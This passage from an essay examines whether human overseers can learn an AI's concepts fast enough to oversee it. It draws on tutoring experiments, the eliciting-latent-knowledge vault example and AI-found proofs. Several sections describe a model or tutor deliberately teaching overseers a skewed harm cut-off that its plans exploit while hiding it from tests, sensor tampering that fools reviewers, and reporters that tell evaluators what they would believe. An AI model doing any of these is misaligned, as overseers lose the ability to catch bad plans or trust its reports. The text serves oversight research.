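Ideas from machines can also add variety, as when professional Go players began to make more moves that had not appeared in earlier games. This is compatible with what happened on Lichess, because players can become more alike if they all adopt the same new moves. If they learned from several different programs, they might gain new moves without becoming more alike.

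Many of the measured effects are small, and some may be brief. Use of "delve" rose and fell within about three years. In the 2023 experiment with 199 people, those who had used the biased AI still judged 82% of the critical samples correctly. Neither research team tested whether the bias lasted until the next day. But a fashionable word is unusually easy to notice and drop, whereas someone whose cut-off has moved from 4.5 to 5.5 has no similar way to notice the change.

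### Steering on purpose

Nobody intended to make podcast hosts say "delve", but a tutor could also teach concepts that serve someone's aims. A company might teach its overseers a narrow concept of harm so that more of its products pass review, or a model with its own aims might teach concepts that make its plans look acceptable.

A small error in what people learn can be dangerous if someone chose where to place it. Suppose overseers should reject every plan that scores above 4.5 on a ten-point scale, but have learned a cut-off of 6.5. If plans are spread evenly over the scale, one in five will fall in the gap and be wrongly approved. But a system that has learned where the gap is can design every plan to fall inside it. A tutor could also hide the error by teaching the correct cut-off in what looked like a test and the wrong one in real lessons. Ordinary testing is more likely to find an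 accidental bias, because the tutor would not be concealing it.

The experiments above show that this kind of steering can work on simple tasks. Vicente and Matute decided in advance which samples their AI would mislabel, and people later misjudged those samples but made almost no errors on the others. Yakura and colleagues decided which words their chatbot would use. Neither the labels nor the words came with an argument that people could examine and reject. But researchers picked the target in both cases, so the results don't show whether any existing tutor tries to steer people.

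Commercial pressure could lead a company to tune its AI tutor to keep learners happy. Such a tutor might praise learners too early and let them stretch a new concept to fit what they already believed, so that they learn only a new name for their old concept. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which was not about teaching but found that flattering answers were common across leading chatbots and increased users' trust and dependence.

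### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to warn people. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with the same tissue task. Some of the 198 participants read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. When they later worked without the AI, they misjudged about 14% of the samples that it had always mislabeled, compared with about 28% for participants who had read no warning.

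A repeat with 243 people included a group who never had the AI. The error rates were 15% with a warning, 24% without one and 6% for people who had always worked alone. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the transfer of bias, because only the unwarned group did reliably worse than the people who had worked alone. However, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. While the AI was still on, the warning made hardly any difference (32% against 35%).

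The wording may matter too. In another experiment, with 175 students, telling people the AI was wrong 20% of the time made them more cautious while using it than telling them nothing. Telling them it was right 80% of the time had no clear benefit. Warnings are easy to add, so they are well worth using, but they probably leave some of the bias in place. Warned and unwarned people did not differ reliably on the evenly divided samples in the two experiments that compared them.

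These experiments did not test safeguards that change the teaching itself, such as using several independent tutors. If one tutor puts the cut-off at 4.5 and another at 6.5, a learner who studies with both will find that they disagree about 5 and 6, and can look at those cases more closely. This works only if the tutors make different mistakes. Two tutors built on the same model might make the same mistake, and a learner would reasonably take their agreement as confirmation.

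Giving different learners different examples may also help, even with a single tutor. Mac Aodha and colleagues point out that their random lessons had this variety, whereas one badly chosen Chinese character could confuse the whole group when everyone studied the same chosen sequence. Random lessons would usually teach more slowly, so a compromise might be to have the tutor choose from several good sequences. For a similar reason, Messeri and Crockett recommend teams whose members have different training and backgrounds.

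Someone other than the tutor's maker should also write the tests. In the cut-off example, a teacher who wanted to hide the error would leave out both 5 and 6. A test of five cases drawn at random from the ten would include at least one of them about 78% of the time, and so could reveal a learner's wrong cut-off. On a longer scale, random cases may not be enough, because few would fall near the boundary. In the experiment with 199 people, participants who had used the biased AI misjudged no more than 2% of samples with 30% or 70% dark cells. A test of only such clear cases would not have detected the problem, so examiners should deliberately include borderline ones.

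An independent test still needs correct answers. For a machine concept, examiners can get them by recording what the model does in many cases before anyone designs the lessons. Such a test would show whether the tutor has described the model's concept accurately, but not whether overseers should use that concept when deciding what to allow. People have to settle that by looking at what happens when overseers use it.

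Records of where a concept came from would make mistakes easier to undo. A useful record would list the model and method that produced the concept, who named it, which examples the lesson used and which candidate concepts the developers dropped. If researchers later found a fault in the method, the company would know which overseers to retrain, and outsiders could look through the discarded concepts for anything important. The records would help individual learners less. Most participants in the tissue experiments knew that the AI made mistakes and many still followed it, so learners may keep using a concept even after finding out that its origin is doubtful.

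Teaching rival concepts side by side addresses the problem before a learner has settled on one boundary. An overseer could learn both the 4.5 and 6.5 versions, see which cases fall under one but not the other, and hear the argument for each. The trial by Palod and colleagues, where some people saw arguments for and against an answer, offers only weak and indirect support for this. Learning both versions also takes longer, so even if the second took only half as long as the first, overseers would get through a third fewer concepts in the same number of hours.

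## Whether people can learn fast enough to oversee AI

Models could be gaining concepts faster than people can learn them, so overseers may not have time for safeguards that lengthen the lessons. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) concluded that improving human understanding might not be enough to make such models safe to rely on, even with honest AI assistants doing the teaching.

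### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the video of the vault so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Most sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video alone.

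This is risky because a sequence of actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look the same as if the diamond were safe. But a predictor that gets this video right must have represented the tampering somewhere, since the tampering is why the diamond still seems to be there. Christiano and colleagues use the term "latent knowledge" for information like this, which the model uses but doesn't show in its output.

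An obvious remedy is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. People would train it on easy cases, where they are sure what happened. But two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, as people do in all the easy cases. Their answers differ in the cases that matter, when the tampering would fool a person.

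### Two proposals and two objections

If people understood more, they could label harder cases, and a reporter that imitated their old understanding would start getting answers wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider having AI assistants help people understand the world better by reading, testing hypotheses and running experiments. They call this "doing science". For the sake of argument, they assume that the assistants are honest and capable.

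They object that gradient descent may gain knowledge more efficiently than science does. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors. Any adjustment that helps will do, whether or not anyone can explain it, whereas people have to understand each change they make to their own beliefs. For example, training a model to predict how a protein folds may be far easier than training one that can also explain why it folds that way. In the vault, the system might use an obscure fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory. Overseers who had not learned the physics would miss this however carefully they looked.

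Christiano and colleagues say that either process could be more efficient for a given kind of knowledge, so this objection doesn't show that science is always slower. But they want a method that works in the worst case and needs only slightly more computation than ordinary training, so one plausible failure is enough for them to reject a method. A company might accept a weaker standard, but it would then need evidence about how people and models compare in typical cases.

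The second proposal doesn't rely on people doing science. Christiano and colleagues describe a person's picture of the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of facts with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities attached. A computer could search through possible changes to this diagram, estimate how well people would predict events after adopting each one, and recommend the best. People would then adopt concepts because those concepts improve their predictions, much as gradient descent selects for predictive accuracy.

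However, the best diagram for predicting the video might have no place for a diamond. It might use quantities that match no familiar object, so that people who adopted it could predict the video very well but no longer say whether the diamond had been stolen. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. (An ontology is the set of things and properties in terms of which someone describes the world.)

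They still hope understanding a finished model is much easier than discovering what it contains. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the program. Working out the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but if we could watch the program run, we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. Once we found the right match, it might seem obviously correct.

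If overseers took a few years to learn a model's concepts, they would be too slow for a company that replaces its models within months. Christiano and colleagues want to establish that people could recognize the right match given enough time, because this might show how to train a reporter that finds it. They don't expect anyone to have time to do this for a real model. People who hope to teach overseers a model's concepts also need the learning to happen while the model is in use.

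### The cost of legibility

A developer could avoid the race by restricting a model to concepts that its overseers already have. The performance lost in this way is the cost of legibility:

cost of legibility = (best performance using any concepts) − (best performance using only the human vocabulary)

Whether the performance loss from missing concepts grows depends on how much those concepts would add. Suppose, for example, that a model's most useful concept adds 1 point to its performance, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. If the model has M concepts and people know the H most useful, the loss is roughly the natural logarithm of M/H. If H stays at 100 while M starts at 100 and doubles every year, the loss starts at zero and rises by about 0.69 points a year without limit. If people instead learn fast enough to know at least the most useful half of the model's concepts, the loss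 never exceeds about 0.69 points.

A fixed vocabulary would do much better if the usefulness of concepts fell off faster. If the second concept added 1/4 of a point, the third 1/9 and so on, all the concepts after the first hundred would add less than 0.01 points in total, and there would be little reason to teach them. Nobody seems to have measured which pattern is more accurate. It probably varies by task, and a company could find out for a particular task by comparing a model trained with the restriction to one trained without it.

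How much performance the restriction sacrifices also affects whether developers will accept it. Christiano and colleagues worry that if systems with incomprehensible plans work very well, someone will have a strong incentive to build them despite the risk. Extending the vocabulary reduces the performance loss, so more developers might agree to the restriction.

### An illustrative race

Suppose that overseers need to know 100 concepts today and already know them all. The number they need doubles every year, while the number they know grows by a fixed amount:

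concepts needed after t years = 100 × 2^t

concepts known after t years = 100 + (learning rate) × t

All of these numbers are invented, but they show how the race works:

| Year | Needed | Known, learning 200 a year | Known, learning 400 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 2 | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| 3 | 800 | 700 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 900 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,100 | 2,100 |

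The slower team falls behind after about 2.7 years and the faster one after about 4.1. Doubling the learning rate, roughly what the Harvard physics tutor achieved, therefore delays the shortfall by less than a year and a half. A gain of 28%, as in the trial at Middlebury College, would delay it by about six months. Both teams know more than they need for the first two years, so a company could easily conclude then that its training program was working.

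If the number of concepts overseers need grows steadily instead, a better tutor can keep them from ever falling behind. Suppose they need 300 more concepts each year. A team that learns 200 a year falls behind at once, but one that learns 400 never does. In the earlier case, the same improvement in teaching only delayed failure, by less than eighteen months.

Forgetting makes even the second case harder. If the faster team loses a tenth of its knowledge every year because people forget or leave, it can never know more than 4,000 concepts, since at that point it would lose 400 a year, as many as it learns. With the need growing by 300 a year, the team would fall behind after about five and a half years.

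We don't know which kind of growth is realistic, because nobody has counted the concepts that overseers need. In the nearest measurement, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. But a neuron is not a concept, and most of those neurons would not matter to an overseer. The number of concepts overseers need could also jump when a company changes how it trains its models, and then stay flat for a while.

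### How fast people learn

It is easier to check whether 200 concepts a year is realistic. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) analyzed 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets, covering math, science and language courses from elementary school to college. They divided each course into small component skills and tracked how often students answered correctly as they practiced each one. Each practice question with feedback typically raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, and students needed about seven questions on average to reach 80% accuracy.

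Well-prepared students needed about four questions, while poorly prepared ones needed more than 13. Both groups improved at similar rates, so most of this difference came from what they knew at the start. If the same is true of overseers, a company would gain more by hiring people who already know related material than by looking for unusually fast learners.

Other studies support the finding, though one gives reason for caution. In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found similar learning rates among more than 15,000 students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, which analyzed 612,000 interactions in college chemistry, found that students' starting knowledge varied widely but their learning rates varied little. However, in *The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited*, Lee, Domingue and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 26 of the original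 datasets and found that the estimated rates changed substantially when they cut the practice records short.

Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, disputes the word "regularity". By his reading, students at the 75th percentile gain about twice as much per question as those at the 25th. He also points out that the analysis starts with the first practice question, so it leaves out what students learned from the preceding lesson. Someone who grasps an idea from the explanation and needs little practice could appear to learn no faster than someone who gets nothing from the explanation. This matters for overseers, who would probably learn a good deal from good explanations.

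Suppose an overseer starts at 25%, the grandmasters' average before they studied, and gains 2.5 percentage points per case. Reaching 80% would take 22 cases, or five and a half hours at 15 minutes each. Learning 200 concepts a year would then take 1,100 hours. An overseer could manage this by studying for a little over half of a normal working year.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Accuracy doesn't rise by the same amount every time, and the grandmasters may have gained more than 2.5 points per example. On the other hand, the students in these datasets, like those in the tutoring trials, used exercises and answers prepared by people who understood the subject. Before overseers can practice a machine concept, someone has to create exercises and answers for it.

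### Experts and proofs found by AI

Mathematicians and computer scientists faced a similar task in late 2026, when AI systems were proving major results faster than anyone could study the proofs. Their experience gives some evidence of how long the best-prepared people take to understand an AI's work.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes the best-documented case. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the APSP problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers and n³ steps for a network of n points. Anthropic's model Claude found a method that lowers both exponents, with no human input during the session. After decades of work, many researchers had come to assume that this was impossible. The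 published version solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, it would save only about 1% of the steps even if nothing else slowed it down, so the result is valuable for the idea behind it.

The idea is a way to multiply two tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are needed. Calculating those entries one at a time is slow, and calculating the whole answer wastes effort on the others. Fast methods for the whole answer save time by reusing intermediate results across many entries. Claude found that with one such method, based on an identity published in 1981, it could skip most of the work needed only for unwanted entries and still share the rest.

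Anthropic gave the proof to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, and they posted their paper on October 5, at most about five weeks later. By then they had replaced a part that Claude had invented with results already in the literature, removed unnecessary algebra and made the proof readable for people outside their specialty. They had also changed a method so that it no longer relied on random choices, and extended it to another problem. These improvements are good evidence that they understood the proof, since it would have been hard to make them otherwise.

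Nine days later, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, published a shorter route to the main idea. In their version, each entry is a sum of six shared products minus one private product that serves only that entry:

[(x₁ + p₁)(y₁ + q₁) + (x₂ − p₁)y₁] + [(x₁ + p₂)(y₂ + q₂) + (x₂ − p₂)y₂] + [x₁(y₃ + q₃) + x₂y₃] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

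Here q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, and the right-hand side is the quantity we want. The x's and y's cancel out, so they can be anything. Karingula and Lovett choose them so that many entries can use the same six products. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the equation by multiplying out the left-hand side.

The simpler proof gives weaker exponents and works only for much narrower tables. This is a small example of how a more legible proof can prove less, although Karingula and Lovett weren't trying to get the best exponents, and someone may yet find a simple proof of the stronger result.

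These experts also started unusually close to the answer, so the missing concept was a small addition to what a few specialists already knew. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other identities and failed. Vassilevska Williams later gave notes from an earlier attempt to publicly available models, which reached the result in about an hour. Without the notes, the models failed at the first step.

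Other proofs were much harder to follow. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described its central construction as "alien craziness". She made some progress by asking OpenAI's Astra model to collect claims scattered across the paper into a clear statement about one component.

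Poor writing was part of the difficulty. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, notes that his colleague Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Gasarch expects people to produce enlightening accounts of the new proofs, but says this will take time. Experts had already unpacked at least one major AI proof by October 19, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). By contrast, the page for Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), released on October 27, lists the level of human understanding as "some parts".

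The largest gap between checking a proof and understanding it came in November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that several people compiled it within hours, but nobody yet understood its steps. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the result the next day.

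*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that mathematicians still couldn't follow the proof a week later. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, one person would need 6,000 hours, or three working years, to read it. But it would be premature to conclude that people can't understand the ideas, because a week is very little time for a proof of this size and Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary.

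### The cost of being first

The 3SUM case suggests that the slow part is making sense of a concept for the first time. Two people working full time for five weeks would have spent about 400 hours. If 20 overseers then learned the concept from a good course in five and a half hours each, they would spend 110 hours in total. A better tutor reduces only those 110 hours.

At this rate, one expert could digest five concepts a year, and a company that wanted to teach 200 would need 40 experts working full time for a year. A large AI company could afford this if it could find the experts. Understanding all 372 of OpenAI's results would take about 74 working years, which is feasible for mathematics as a whole but would take up much of the researchers' time in some small fields. The 400 hours is an upper limit for an unusually accessible proof, so others could take much longer.

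Mathematicians may come to value this work more. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes a lecture in which Terence Tao calls for less emphasis on generating proofs and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof of each rather than the first. AI can help with digestion too. Karingula and Lovett used many AI agents to look for simplifications, then refined the argument with ChatGPT. If digestion becomes mostly automatic, the estimate of 400 hours could fall a lot.

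It is unusually safe to rely on AI explanations of proofs, however, because a computer can check the proof itself. Readers who doubt an AI's account of the Riemann proof can at least be confident that the theorem is true. An overseer reviewing a plan for the vault can't rely on Lean in the same way, because nobody can write "the diamond is still there" as a statement that Lean could check against the real world. If the AI explained the plan wrongly, the overseer could approve a plan that lets someone steal the diamond.

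For the same reason, mathematicians can use a theorem before they understand it. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Not knowing why is disappointing for a mathematician but not dangerous. Where developers can state a safety requirement exactly and have a computer check it, overseers could also rely on results they don't understand, and so learn far fewer concepts. Most requirements that involve people or the physical world are too vague to be checked this way.

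### Dividing, choosing and compressing

Overseers can divide the concepts among themselves. If ten people each learn a different 200 concepts a year, the team learns 2,000 a year and, in the illustrative race, falls behind after about 7.2 years, compared with 2.7 for one person. Companies already divide work among specialists, so this is probably the easiest improvement to make.

But a specialist may miss a danger that depends on two concepts at once. If ten people divide 100 concepts equally, only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs (9%) have both concepts assigned to the same person. The attack on the vault camera would combine knowledge of transistors and of how the alarm system works, and the experts on each might find nothing wrong. The team would need people who know a little about many concepts and can tell when to bring two specialists together.

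Overseers can also limit their learning to the concepts that bear on their decisions. Christiano and colleagues point out that people who learned that the camera's footage was false could reject the plan without knowing how the tampering worked, or anything else about the AI's thinking. If overseers needed only a tenth as many concepts, and still learned 200 relevant ones a year, that would affect the race as much as having ten times as many people.

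It is hard to recognize an important concept before learning it. Without understanding the concepts, developers could weaken each one inside the model and see whether the model's plans change. This would find concepts that the model uses often. It could easily miss one that affects a single plan in ten thousand, such as the fact about transistors, and a rare concept might cause the worst outcome.

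Compression is more promising in the long run because it could make the learning rate grow. If a few general ideas can replace hundreds of separate ones, people will learn more each year as researchers find those ideas. If a team's learning rate started at 200 and doubled every year, the team would keep up indefinitely with a need that started at 100 and doubled every year. The simplified 3SUM proof shows that a machine's idea can be simplified quickly, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens. Some knowledge may not compress at all. For example, a model might use millions of small regularities to predict how proteins fold, with no simpler principle behind them.

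### If machine concepts drift away

All three replies depend on new concepts being about as hard to learn as the old ones. Hewitt and colleagues predict that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen once models surpass people, which could make new concepts harder to learn. A model trained on human writing is likely to learn how people decide that something is a tree, because this helps it predict what they will write. But it may use quite different concepts to predict what the tree will do. A very capable model could then discuss trees in ordinary terms while basing its plans on those other concepts.

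The recent proofs provide evidence on both sides. Claude's 3SUM method combines an identity from 1981 with an approach people had already tried, and AlphaZero's teachable concepts seemed to be new combinations of this kind too. The construction in the Unique Games proof looked alien even to a specialist, but these were first impressions of a badly written paper, and a clearer account may reveal something more familiar. Mathematics is also a favorable case, because people chose the questions and stated them in human terms.

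Drift would greatly affect whether overseers can keep up. If each year's concepts took 20% longer to learn than the previous year's, the team that began by learning 400 a year would never learn more than 2,400 in total. It would eventually fall behind even if the number of concepts overseers need grew slowly and steadily. A company could check for drift by recording how many hours its overseers take to learn each new concept and comparing the results from one generation of models to the next.

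### Honest answers and correct feedback

Overseers might need to learn less if they trained the model to answer their questions honestly. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting the model's answers can't guarantee honesty, even if every correction is right.

They call an answer honest if the AI considers it the most probable one given what it has observed. An honest answer can therefore be wrong. An evaluator, who might be a person or a program, rewards answers that match their own best guess. An evaluation simulator is an AI that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, like the human simulator in the vault.

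Suppose an engineer trains a model to classify code as correct or incorrect. The engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss certain subtle bugs that don't appear in training. An honest model would report such a bug if it found one, while an evaluation simulator would label the code correct. Both get perfect scores in training because the engineer makes no mistakes there, so the scores don't favor the honest model.

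The theorem generalizes this example. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and the training method doesn't favor any of the models that score equally well, training may produce an evaluation simulator. A companion result covers evaluators who make mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict. An honest model then loses points whenever the evaluator is wrong, so every model that scores as well as possible is an evaluation simulator.

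The main theorem doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods favor some models over others that perform equally well, and the theorem wouldn't apply to a method that favored honest models. Christiano and colleagues explored several ways to build in such a preference, for example by changing training so that direct translation becomes the easier solution, but found possible failures in each.

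Teaching overseers more concepts helps with the companion result, because they make fewer mistakes in training, but it only partly helps with the main result. Suppose overseers would misjudge 100 out of 1,000 kinds of situation, and better teaching cuts this to 20. A dishonest reporter then has fewer chances to mislead them. But if the system searches for plans that look good to people, it may still find those 20, and correct feedback on the other 980 can't rule this out.

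Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. The theorem would then no longer apply directly, because the feedback would depend on the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Overseers who knew which internal activity corresponded to the diamond's position could reward the reporter for using it, even when the video was misleading.

But to find that activity, they would have to solve the problem of ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, though they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's picture of the world. If the predictor represented the vault without anything that matched a diamond, overseers would need to learn some of the predictor's concepts before they could say which answer was honest.
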